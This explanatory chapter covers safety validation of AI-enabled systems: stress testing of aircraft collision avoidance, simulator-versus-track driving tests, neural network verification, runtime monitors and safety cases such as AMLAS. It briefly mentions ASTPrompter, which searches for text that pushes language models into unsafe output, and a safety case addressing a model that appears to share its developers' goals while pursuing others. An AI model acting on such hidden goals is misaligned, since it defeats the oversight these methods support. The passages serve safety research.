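Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. ACAS X later became an international standard. A run failed if it produced a near mid-air collision, defined as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The researchers drew 100 two-aircraft starting situations from a statistical model based on radar data, choosing ones likely to lead to conflict, and ran 2,000 iterations of the search on each. They found near mid-air collisions in 18 of the 100. With three aircraft and 1,000 iterations, they found them in 25 of 100.

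They also compared tree search with direct Monte Carlo simulation, giving each the same computing time on a laptop. Tree search found more collisions as the time increased, while direct simulation found none at any time limit they tried. This is strong evidence that tree search finds rare failures faster. The 18% is the share of starting situations from which the search could reach a collision, however unlikely the path, so it is not a failure rate.

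Several of the two-aircraft failures depended on timing. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded, so the pilot began climbing from below the other aircraft. The three-aircraft search revealed a different problem. ACAS X coordinated aircraft in pairs, and in rare cases all three received conflicting messages and the same instruction, so they drew closer without gaining vertical separation. The development team already knew about this problem and was working on it.

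In some of the other failures, a pilot suddenly accelerated towards the other aircraft. The researchers judged these failures even rarer than their model predicted, because real pilots receive an earlier warning of nearby traffic that makes such a blunder less likely. The simulator left out the effect of that warning. A search for the most likely failure can therefore rank failures wrongly if the model of people's behaviour is incomplete.

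A large number of failures can also come from a small number of faults. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) tested a component that GE was developing to turn a list of waypoints into a flight path. A run counted as a failure when the stated length of a turn disagreed with its angle and radius. In 5,000 runs, adaptive stress testing produced 4,394 failures, compared with 24 for the cross-entropy method and 5 for direct simulation. But many of the failures arose when two identical waypoints followed each other, and the search kept returning to known failures to find more likely versions. The developers still had to work out how many separate faults there were and whether any would matter in the complete flight management system.

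### Comparing two systems

A regulator deciding whether to replace an old system wants to know where the new one would do worse. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, in *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, run two simulators side by side with the same seeds, one containing the new system and the other the old. The search gains a bonus if the new system fails and loses it if the old one fails, so it looks for situations that only the old system handles safely. The reward is also higher when the new system comes closer to failure, when the old one stays further from it, and when both runs are likely.

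In the 2018 experiments, the researchers compared ACAS X with TCAS, the system it was meant to replace, from 2,700 starting situations. They kept the ten best runs from each situation. Of these 27,000 runs, 28 from ten starting situations contained a near mid-air collision with ACAS X but not with TCAS. When they swapped the two systems in the search, they found 39 runs from 22 starting situations with a near mid-air collision under TCAS but not ACAS X.

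Lee and colleagues found it reassuring that this agreed with ordinary simulation studies in which ACAS X was safer overall. The agreement is only weak support, because the counts depend on the search method as well as on the systems. The individual cases are more useful because some showed that ACAS X's later alerts, which spare pilots unnecessary warnings, could leave too little time when an aircraft was climbing or descending fast.

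The method has since spread to other fields. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies it to ships. *ASTPrompter* (Hardy, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extends it to language models, searching for text that is likely to occur in ordinary use and leads the model to produce unsafe output.

### Taking simulated failures to a test track

The main objection to all these results is that a failure in simulation may not happen in reality. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested this with a real car in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. The team, from the University of California, Berkeley, the motoring association AAA and LG, used LG's driving simulator and built a detailed digital copy of part of GoMentum Station, a test site in Concord, California.

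The researchers described the scenario in Scenic, a language in which a short program defines a range of scenes and how likely each one is. The car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates and walks on. The program varied when the pedestrian started (after 7 to 15 seconds), how far they walked before hesitating (4 to 7 metres) and how long they hesitated (1 to 3 seconds). VerifAI, a Berkeley toolkit, then drew values from these ranges, ran the simulations and calculated each margin using the 2.5-metre requirement described above. Other teams have used VerifAI to test an aircraft taxiing system and a full driving system, according to *A Scenario-Based Platform for Testing Autonomous Vehicle Behavior Prediction Models in Simulation* (2021).

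About 2% of the 1,294 simulated cases were unsafe. The researchers tested seven of the cases on the track: two unsafe, three safe but close to unsafe ones, and two comfortably safe. The car was a Lincoln running Apollo 3.5, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. A motorised platform pulled a dummy pedestrian across the road.

| Simulated case | Smallest distance in simulation (m) | Smallest distances on the track (m) | Unsafe track runs |
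|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe 1 | 2.23 | 2.06 to 6.19 | 2 of 4 |
| Unsafe 2 | 1.91 | 1.58 to 3.24 | 3 of 4 |
| Marginal 1 | 4.05 | 7.20 to 7.89 | 0 of 2 |
| Marginal 2 | 4.78 | 3.40 to 14.38 | 0 of 5 |
| Marginal 3 | 5.85 | 1.94 to 6.36 | 1 of 3 |
| Safe 1 | 5.45 | 2.79 to 8.50 | 0 of 3 |
| Safe 2 | 5.95 | 6.36 to 9.00 | 0 of 2 |

Five of the eight track runs (62.5%) of cases the simulator had marked as unsafe were unsafe, and in one of them the vehicle hit the dummy. Of the 15 runs of cases marked as safe or marginal, 14 (93.3%) stayed safe. Unsafe behaviour was about nine times as common in the cases marked as unsafe, so the simulator was good at picking out cases worth testing. But the eight runs covered only two cases, both from the same cluster of simulated failures. The researchers left out another group, in which the pedestrian started late, because the track equipment could not easily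 reproduce it.

Recordings from the car helped explain the failures. In the collision, Apollo had failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. Poor planning caused four of the other five unsafe runs, with the car alternating between giving way and pulling ahead. In the remaining one, Apollo wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car.

Track tests are too slow to replace the simulator. About eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half day to do around 25 runs.

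### How researchers check a simulator

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* that a simulator can give false alarms, which are failures that never happen in reality, or create false confidence by hiding real failures. False alarms waste engineers' time, but a track test can expose them. False confidence is harder to detect because testers who try only the simulated failures on the track will never see what the simulator missed. Fremont and colleagues could detect it because they also tested cases on the track that were safe in simulation. In one marginal case, the minimum distance was 5.85 metres in simulation but 1.94 metres on the track.

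One way to check a simulator is to replay a real test in it. For four track runs with accurate position records, Fremont and colleagues measured what the pedestrian had done, put those values into the simulator and ran it five times. They compared the car's paths using a measure of the worst mismatch in position or timing. The real and simulated paths differed by about 5 to 11 metres or seconds, while the repeated simulations differed from each other by about 1 to 4, so random variation between simulations explains only part of the gap. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not model a slight slope properly. The researchers concluded that the simulator was not accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

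Another check replaces simulated parts with real ones, one at a time, to find out which part causes the mismatch. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) used a model car on indoor tracks to compare full simulation, a real car receiving simulated images, a real car with virtual obstacles added to its real camera and depth data, and fully real driving. Errors in the car's sensor data changed its behaviour more than errors in how it moved. Of the three artificial set-ups, the one with virtual obstacles came closest to real driving and was the only one to reproduce the real failures. The experiment separates the causes well, but results from a model car indoors cannot establish how large each error would be for a full-sized car on a road.

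A simulator can therefore be good enough for one purpose but not another. Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, said a simulator suitable for testing a car's planning may be unsuitable for testing its sensors. Comparisons within one simulator are also easier to defend than absolute results. *Fail2Drive* (2026), a simulated driving benchmark, pairs each altered scene with an ordinary one at the same place and with the same traffic, so many of the simulator's errors affect both scenes.

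The strongest check on a simulator is whether simulated and real tests agree on which runs pass, but research often doesn't check this. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality in driving tests, and 94% reported some form of measurement or validation. But only 61 combined different kinds of measure, such as sensor accuracy and safety outcomes, and even those did not necessarily show which errors changed a test's result.

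### When a search finds nothing

Lee and colleagues' search found no near mid-air collision in 82 of the 100 two-aircraft situations. They could not tell whether such a collision was impossible from those starting points or the search had missed it. A search can settle on one promising region and miss failures elsewhere. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) therefore recommends spreading tests evenly when testers don't know where failures are likely and the hardest cases have revealed none.

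Developers can't treat a search that finds no failures like a series of random tests that all passed, because the search chooses each test using the results of earlier ones.

Testers can instead measure coverage, meaning how thoroughly they have explored the possible disturbances. One measure, called dispersion, is the radius of the largest region that contains no test. Any gap can still contain a failure, and closing the gaps takes a fine grid of tests, which soon becomes too large. Dividing just the Berkeley scenario's three ranges into steps of a tenth of a second or metre gives 48,000 combinations.

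Corso and colleagues describe another option when full coverage is impossible, which is to stop testing once new tests add little coverage. But coverage also stops growing when a search is stuck.

Even complete coverage would apply only to the disturbances the testers included. The Berkeley pedestrian always walked in a straight line at one metre per second, so no number of runs could have shown how the car would respond to a child running into the road.

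## What can be proved about an AI system instead of tested?

A search that finds no failure may still have missed one on an input it didn't try. For some systems, formal verification can rule out such failures by proving mathematically that a property holds for every input in a defined set. For a neural network, the property is that every input in a specified region produces an output in a permitted set.

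### A proof for two units

Consider a tiny network with two inputs, *x₁* and *x₂*, which can each take any value from 0 to 1:

*y* = ReLU(*x₁* − *x₂*) + ReLU(*x₂* − *x₁*)

A ReLU (rectified linear unit), a common building block of neural networks, passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into 0. Suppose we want to show that *y* always stays below 1.5. Testing can't prove this, because there are infinitely many inputs.

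The simplest method, interval bounds, tracks the smallest and largest possible values at each step. Both differences lie between −1 and 1, so each unit outputs between 0 and 1, and *y* lies between 0 and 2. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the property, because they allow both units to output 1 at once, which would require *x₁* to be both larger and smaller than *x₂*.

Splitting the problem into cases gives an exact bound. If *x₁* is at least as large as *x₂*, the second unit outputs 0 and *y* = *x₁* − *x₂*, which is at most 1. If *x₁* is smaller, the first unit outputs 0 and *y* = *x₂* − *x₁*, which is also at most 1. These cases cover every input, so *y* never exceeds 1 and the property holds.

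Linear bounds give the same answer without splitting because they track how each unit depends on the inputs. When *z* is between −1 and 1, ReLU(*z*) is never more than (*z* + 1)/2. Adding this bound for the two units gives (*x₁* − *x₂* + 1)/2 + (*x₂* − *x₁* + 1)/2, where the inputs cancel and leave 1. In larger networks the bounds are somewhat loose and get looser with each layer, so the leading tools combine linear bounds with splitting.

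Interval and linear bounds are incomplete methods when used alone, because they can end in "unknown" even if the property holds. Given enough time, a complete method always ends with either a proof or a counterexample, an input that breaks the property. The time can be enormous because each unit can be on or off, so a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that the problem is NP-complete. It showed how to turn any logic puzzle of a standard hard type into a network and a property, so that a counterexample exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. No known method solves all such puzzles quickly, although many practical networks are far easier than the worst case.

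### The compressed aircraft tables

Reluplex, a verification method developed at Stanford, was an early success on networks built for a real task, collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision avoidance system for these aircraft, looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers had compressed an early version of the table into 45 networks totalling less than 3 megabytes. Each network had 300 ReLU units and used the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds to score five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

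Reluplex starts with a trial solution that may violate some of the ReLU constraints, then fixes the violations one at a time. It splits a unit into its on and off cases only after repairing that unit five times, which avoids most of the splitting. Katz and colleagues used it to check ten properties.

| Property | Networks checked | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 |
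| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advice | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | Proved for all |
| The advice is consistent in a particular region (six properties) | 1 each | Proved for 4, counterexample for 1, no answer for 1 |

The 35 networks with counterexamples were behaving acceptably. They tended to repeat their previous advice, even when the other aircraft was far away, and the property did not account for that. The single counterexample in the last row revealed a real fault, a situation where the network disagreed with the table it was meant to reproduce. The developers planned to retrain the network. A verification tool reports both kinds of result in the same way, so people still have to judge whether the written property is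 the one they want.

### What the tools can handle now

The proofs for the first property took Reluplex about 110 hours. In the 2026 VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for verification tools, three tools each settled all 186 questions about these aircraft networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. All three gave the same results, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes a competition with 13 tools and 30 groups of problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports 8 teams and 25 groups. The 2026 winner was α,β-CROWN, from a team led at the University of Illinois. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. Its results on some groups show how much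 difficulty varies.

| Networks | Parameters in the largest | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Image classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

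The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN resolved every problem for a network with 138 million parameters but left 77 unresolved for transformers less than a thousandth of that size. The kind of network and the size of the input region also matter. The people who proposed the problems removed easy ones from several groups, so the table does not show how often a proof would succeed on ordinary images.

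Most of the image questions are about robustness, which means that the network gives the same answer for every picture that differs from a chosen photograph by no more than a small amount per pixel. The traffic-sign group is the closest to the stop-sign detector. Its three networks recognise German road signs with accuracies of 82% to 96%, and the questions allow each pixel to change by at most 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 units. No tool proved any of the 45 properties in this group. Even a proof would have covered only small changes to one photograph, not all pictures of that sign.

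Developers can train a network to make such proofs easier, but this makes the network less accurate. One network in the competition was trained to tolerate changes of up to 2 in 255 brightness levels. It classified 84% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that the answer was also robust for 66%. For a network of the same design trained to tolerate changes of up to 8 levels, the figures were 57% and 35%.

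For language, the competition uses a tiny classifier that could, for example, screen questions to a medical chatbot. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the proof covers only what the classifier does with those numbers. The best tools settled all 1,080 verification questions in this group, finding counterexamples for 662. But each counterexample is a list of numbers that may not correspond to any sentence a person could type.

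### Whether to trust the prover

Verification tools can themselves have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition, including the winner, gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as wrong or as lacking a valid counterexample. The organisers can check a counterexample by running it through the network. A false proof is much harder to catch, because they notice it only if another tool finds a counterexample.

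In the transformer group, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions, 77 more than the winner. No tool found a counterexample, but images with known counterexamples had been filtered out. The competition therefore can't show whether all 200 proofs are correct, and ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere.

Rounding is another source of error. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds at every step, so a proof may not hold for the running network when an output is very close to the limit. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that Reluplex used rounded arithmetic and could not guarantee its answers. Ladner and colleagues suggest that the competition should eventually require each tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

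Independent checking matters more as AI writes the tools. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. It scored 97% of the winner's points in the main track, and the organisers marked none of its answers as wrong.

### From one answer to a whole flight

Each aircraft property describes a single piece of advice. Even if a network always advises a turn when another aircraft is directly ahead, the turn may come too late, or later advice may reverse it. Reachability analysis deals with this by combining the network with equations for how the aircraft moves.

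Suppose a taxiing aircraft starts within 5 metres of the centre line, and an engineer has proved that the controller removes between 40% and 60% of its remaining distance from the line each second. After one second the aircraft must be within 3 metres of the line, and after two seconds within 1.8 metres. These ranges are reachable sets, which contain every position the aircraft could have at a given time. If none of them includes the edge of the runway, the aircraft can't leave the runway under the assumed conditions.

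Real reachable sets have complicated shapes, so tools usually enclose them in simpler, larger ones. If the larger set is safe, the real one is too. But the extra space can build up over many steps until the larger set includes a crash that could never happen.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, avoided this by working backwards from collisions. They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the networks, which left a finite number of inputs to run one by one. For each group of collision states, they calculated where the aircraft could have been a second earlier and kept only the states in which the network would have given the advice that led there. If repeating this step led back to two aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, where ACAS Xu is not yet active, the rounded system could allow a collision. They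 then replayed the encounter without rounding.

The researchers made the conditions favourable, with perfect sensors, instant compliance with the advice and another aircraft that flew in a straight line at constant speed. The method still usually found a collision in less than a minute, and aircraft guided by the original networks collided too. In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of the other's path when the network turned it back in.

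Random simulation was much worse than the backward method at finding extreme cases. Bak and Tran ran 150 million simulated encounters in which the aircraft were also converging in altitude. In the collisions that occurred, the aircraft using the system never flew faster than 343 feet per second, while the backward method found a collision at 964 feet per second.

They did obtain a proof for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, after checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. The proof covers the distance between the aircraft only at one-second intervals. It also applies only to the version with rounded inputs, so a developer who wants to rely on it has to build the rounding into the product.

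### Proofs about what a camera might see

The aircraft networks have five inputs with a clear physical meaning. A camera supplies thousands of pixels, and someone has to specify which images can occur at each position. *Safety Validation*, a web summary of research by Corso and co-workers, describes an attempt to do this for an aircraft that uses a wing-mounted camera to steer along a runway.

The researchers trained a second network, called a generator, on pictures from a flight simulator. Given the aircraft's position, the generator produces a plausible picture of the runway. They then joined it to the steering network, which took the generated picture as its input. Ladner and colleagues describe the joined network as having only four inputs: the distance from the centre line, the heading error and two numbers that vary the scene. With so few inputs, the researchers could calculate reachable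 sets, and found that the steering network kept the aircraft safe for all images the generator could produce.

Showing that the generator covers what a real camera will see is now a bigger obstacle than the calculation. VNN-COMP 2026 included 60 questions about whether the joined network's steering stayed close to a simpler formula, and nine tools settled all of them. But if the generator never produces a wet runway with glare, the proof doesn't cover that case, however many positions it includes. The training pictures also came from a simulator, so the proof may not hold where the simulator differs from reality.

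In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) try to measure how well such assumptions hold. They record how often the vision system misjudges its position, instead of modelling images, and put a range around each error rate. They then calculate the highest chance of failure for any rates within those ranges. Before using the system somewhere new, they collect more data and estimate the probability that the new error rates fall inside the old ranges.

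For example, suppose the vision system misjudges its position in 2% to 6% of images, and the system is safe in at least 99% of runs if the rate stays in that range. If data from a new site make it 90% likely that the rate there is also between 2% and 6%, the engineer can be 90% confident in the 99% figure. A wider range would raise the confidence but weaken the safety figure. This makes the assumption about the error rate explicit, although the 90% also depends on a prior belief about the new site. Peper and colleagues have tried the method only on an artificial route-following task and a simulated car climbing a hill.

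### Watching for the edge of the proof

A proof doesn't cover conditions outside its assumptions, so the deployed system needs a runtime monitor, a program that detects during use when those assumptions no longer hold. Some monitors are simple. For example, Bak and Tran's proof assumes a speed between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, which an aircraft can check by comparing its speed with those two limits. There is no comparable check for whether a generator could have produced a given camera image.

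Out-of-distribution detection is meant to fill this gap. It measures how much an input differs from the training data and raises an alarm when the difference exceeds a threshold. Hodge and colleagues also include methods that look for uncertainty in the network or for unsafe outputs. The causes of out-of-distribution inputs they list include a blurred camera, heavier rain than the designers expected, and software that reads a Fahrenheit temperature as Celsius. Checking only the stated operating conditions would miss some important cases, such as a rare European sign that the network never learned. They also want developers to decide in advance how to handle an alarm, from the immediate response to the later repair.

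The monitor also needs validation before deployment, because it can miss a dangerous input or raise a false alarm. Suppose one image in 1,000 is unlike the training data, and the monitor catches 95% of these but also raises an alarm on 1% of ordinary images. In 100,000 images, it will catch 95 of the 100 unusual ones and raise 999 false alarms, so about 91% of its alarms will be false. If the car brakes at every alarm, the monitor creates a new hazard. Raising the alarm threshold reduces the false alarms but misses more of the unusual images.

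Testers also need to check that alarms come early enough. A car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 10 metres during a half-second delay, which is a fifth of the distance to a stop sign first detected 50 metres away.

Finding suitable test images is the hardest part. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses at most one unusual image in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 independent unusual images, and the monitor must catch them all. The images must include kinds that the developer did not use to set the threshold. To measure the risk of the detector and monitor both failing, testers have to run the two together and count the images on which the detector is wrong and the monitor raises no alarm. They can't just multiply the detector's error rate by the monitor's miss rate, because the same condition, such as low sun, may confuse both.

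## How do test results become an argument that a system is safe enough?

A developer preparing to release the stop-sign detector may have results from road trials and simulator searches, a few proofs, and test results for a runtime monitor. Each covers different conditions and relies on different assumptions, and none alone shows that the car is safe enough. A safety case combines them in a written argument that other people can check. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the first formal use of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Rules for air traffic control and some medical devices now also require them, as does UL 4600, an American standard for driverless vehicles.

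### The parts of a safety case

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "the detector meets its safety requirements on British roads". This claim is too broad for one test to support, so the writer chooses a strategy for splitting it into smaller claims, and keeps splitting until each has evidence. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a standard way of drawing such arguments, gives each part its own shape.

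| Part | Shape in GSN | Example for the stop-sign detector |
|---|---|---|
| Claim (GSN calls it a goal) | Rectangle | The detector meets its requirements in fog |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | Argue separately from tests and from proofs |
| Context | Rectangle with rounded ends | The document describing the fog expected on the car's routes |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | The safety engineers identified the right requirements |
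| Justification | Oval marked J | Why the tested fog levels match the expected ones |
| Evidence (GSN calls it a solution) | Circle | The report of the fog tests |

Arrows run from each claim down to whatever supports it, and a small diamond marks a claim that still has no support. A reviewer can follow the arrows from the top claim to a test report and question each step.

Writers sometimes leave out the step that explains why a piece of evidence supports a claim. Feakins and colleagues found this in a published argument about an advanced AI model, which claimed that the model posed no risk of a new kind of cyberattack and gave test results as evidence without explaining why they supported the claim. The same mistake for the stop-sign detector would be to support the claim about fog with a 99.5% test score, without showing that the test included any fog.

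### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS, the University of York guidance introduced earlier, describes how developers can build a safety case for a machine-learned component as they develop it. Each stage ends with an argument template, which the developers fill in with details of their own system. Together, the completed templates form the component's safety case. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) warn in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that reusing an argument where it doesn't fit can be dangerous.

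| Stage | Question | Main documents produced | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | What must the component do to keep the whole system safe? | Safety requirements for the component | The component meets these requirements in the defined environment |
| 2. Requirements | What measurable properties must the model have? | Machine-learning safety requirements and the results of validating them | The measurable requirements are a valid translation of the component's requirements |
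| 3. Data | Are the data good enough for training and testing? | Data requirements and their justification, three data sets, a log of how the team made them, validation results | The data are sufficient to develop and verify the model |
| 4. Learning | Did the team build the model in a suitable way? | The model, a development log, internal test results | The development of the model is sufficient |
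| 5. Verification | Does the model meet its requirements on data its developers never used? | Verification results and a justification of the data | The model satisfies each machine-learning safety requirement |
| 6. Deployment | Does it still meet them inside the real system? | A log of assumptions, a report on the hardware and software, integration test results | The deployed component meets its safety requirements |

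The team often has to go back to an earlier step. If the detector fails in fog during verification, for example, the developers may need more pictures taken in fog or a different requirement.

### From obeying stop signs to a test score

Paterson and colleagues illustrate the stages with a hypothetical road-sign detector. The car must obey all traffic signs. For stop signs, the engineers first decide how many misses per 1,000 miles are tolerable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. They then divide that number by the number of stop signs the car passes in 1,000 miles. If one miss is tolerable and the car passes 500 signs, the chance of missing any one sign can be at most one in 500.

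The camera sees each sign in many frames, so the engineers also work out how many of those frames the detector has to get right. The car's top speed and its braking on a bad road determine how far away it must see the sign. The example ends up with three requirements for the component:

- It must detect any stop sign on the car's planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of frames where a stop sign is within 80 metres.
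- The probability of reporting a stop sign that does not exist must be below 1% in each frame.
- It must place each stop sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The 95% requirement can mean two things. If the detector has to find each sign in 95% of the frames that show it, the car gets many chances to detect every sign. If 95% is an average over all frames, a detector could miss one sign in 20 completely and still pass. The limit on false reports also depends on the rest of the car. At 30 frames per second, a 1% error rate would produce about 1,080 false reports an hour, so the braking software has to wait until the detector reports the same sign in several frames.

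In the second stage, the developers turn these requirements into scores for a network that draws labelled boxes on images. They measure a box's position by intersection over union, which is the area it shares with the correct box divided by the total area the two cover. If both boxes are 10 pixels square and the network's box is 2 pixels too far right, they share 80 pixels and cover 120, so the score is 0.67. A common overall score, mean average precision, combines this measure of position with precision (the share of reported signs that are real) and recall (the share of real signs that the network finds). The performance requirement in the example is a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs.

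The robustness requirement is that the system keeps that score as conditions change. The example lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of daylight, damage to the sign and how much of the sign is hidden. This makes 1,728 combinations.

The developers then have to show, through expert review or simulation, that a model with a score of 0.90 would meet all three component requirements. A detector that never gives a false report but finds only 90% of the signs can score 0.90 and still miss the 95% requirement. The team would then need a higher threshold or a separate requirement for recall.

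### Data, training and independent tests

Under AMLAS, data should be relevant, accurate, balanced and complete, and the example shows how much judgement this takes. The pictures come from Germany but the car will drive in Britain, so the team has to remove pictures of signs that aren't used on British roads. The team merges some wildlife warning signs into one category because there are too few pictures of them. It also adds artificial images of heavy rain because there are too few real ones.

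Each of these fixes needs its own justification. Merging the wildlife signs balances the data by changing the categories, which is reasonable only if the car should respond to all the signs in the same way. The artificial rain, like any simulator, needs evidence that the network responds to it as it would to real rain.

The team chooses YOLO, a widely used object detector, and starts from a network trained for an autonomous truck. The team records its reasons for both choices in the development log. Training produces many candidate models, several of which meet the requirements. The team compares how often each one misses signs and how often it reports signs that aren't there, and considers what each mistake would make the car do.

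Testers verify the system on data that the developers have not used, and they include a high share of difficult cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but the resulting score is not an estimate of how likely the system is to fail in real use.

Fog is a particular problem for the example car's sensors, so the testers use DeepCert, a tool that gradually adds fog to the test images to find the level at which the detector no longer meets its requirement. In an illustrative graph, the score falls below 0.90 at fog levels above 0.5 on the tool's scale. If the fog on the car's routes stays below that level, the testers can argue that the detector is robust enough. They also need evidence of how thick real fog is at level 0.5 so that they can compare it with weather records.

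### The model that goes into the car

The car's small computer needs a lighter version of the software used for training, and this version stores the network's parameters less precisely. The network in the car therefore differs slightly from the one that passed verification. The team has to repeat the verification tests on the car's hardware and show that the component still meets its three requirements.

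The assumptions log also records what kinds of input the team expects and how the car will detect any other kinds. Paterson and colleagues distinguish two kinds of monitoring after release. Online monitoring checks the component's performance during use and can switch the car to a backup. Offline monitoring checks whether the requirements are still right. For example, the developers of a prostate cancer tool in clinical use discovered a hazard they had missed during design. The tool could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue on its map, so the team had to revisit its hazard analysis.

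### From the detector to the whole car

AMLAS assumes that engineers have already identified the right safety requirements for the whole system. If they haven't, even a perfect argument about the detector is of little use. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) provides a companion method, in eight stages, for producing a safety case for the complete system in its environment.

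The environment includes other people. The University of York's *Safe autonomous systems* gives the examples of a driverless car among other cars, traffic lights and pedestrians, and a medical AI tool whose effect depends on many clinical staff. The danger of a false report from the stop-sign detector depends partly on whether the driver behind can stop in time, so the same error rate could be acceptable on a quiet street but not on a motorway. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) describes SACE as a method for complex but known operating conditions, and adapts it to trains still at the concept stage.

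The engineers also need to decide when the remaining risk is low enough. British safety law commonly requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable". Feakins and colleagues explain that this principle allows the person responsible for a risk to stop reducing it when further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. The safety case should record that decision and the reasons for it.

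A system can meet its technical requirements and still treat people unfairly. If the detector works less well on worn signs, districts that rarely replace their signs will bear more of the risk. York's BIG argument (Balanced, Integrated and Grounded) adds claims about such effects. It combines AMLAS and SACE with Principles-based Ethics Assurance, which builds on four principles from medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting people's autonomy, and justice. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World-first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI* presents BIG as suitable for the most advanced AI models as well as for robots. The foundation is a partner in the York centre that developed BIG, and the announcement includes no results from a deployed system.

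### Uses so far, and language models

Paterson and colleagues list several uses of AMLAS. One team applied it to the AI Clinician, a system that recommends doses of fluids and drugs for patients with sepsis. Clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to work out together which treatments would be unsafe and how the system's advice could lead to them. Another team built a complete safety argument for a wildfire alert system around the hazards of missing a real fire and reporting a false one. Borg and colleagues independently applied the method to a car's automatic braking for pedestrians and published a critical evaluation.

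AMLAS is intended mainly for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples before deployment, and the 2025 paper places large language models outside its main focus. Hawkins and colleagues suggested in the original guidance that other types of learning might also benefit, and the AI Clinician does use reinforcement learning. Paterson and colleagues still list reinforcement and unsupervised learning as areas where the method needs more work.

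AMLAS is difficult to apply to language models from the first stage. A stop-sign detector performs one task in a known vehicle, while companies release general-purpose models for a huge range of uses. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) points out that this makes it hard for the model's developer to describe the environment, identify hazards or write safety requirements. The developer of each application has to do that work.

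Feakins and colleagues, also at York, sketch a safety case for an advanced general-purpose model. The top claim is that the model does not lead to catastrophic impact. The argument covers the danger that the model could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the danger that it could appear to share its developers' goals while pursuing others. For each danger, it includes controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. The evidence comes from published research on various models, so the sketch shows how to organise such a case but does not show that any particular model is safe.

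They also say that many existing safety cases for advanced models rely too heavily on tests run shortly before release. They argue that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that a test flight without a crash is only one part of the evidence.

### Arguing towards a conclusion already reached

A developer who wants to release a product has an incentive to seek evidence that it is safe and to stop looking once the argument seems complete. Bloomfield and Rushby, who helped pioneer structured safety cases, consider complacency and this kind of confirmation bias the main hazards of the approach. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists confirmation bias among the published criticisms, along with poor guidance on writing good arguments, dependence on the regulator's culture and weak treatment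 of uncertainty.

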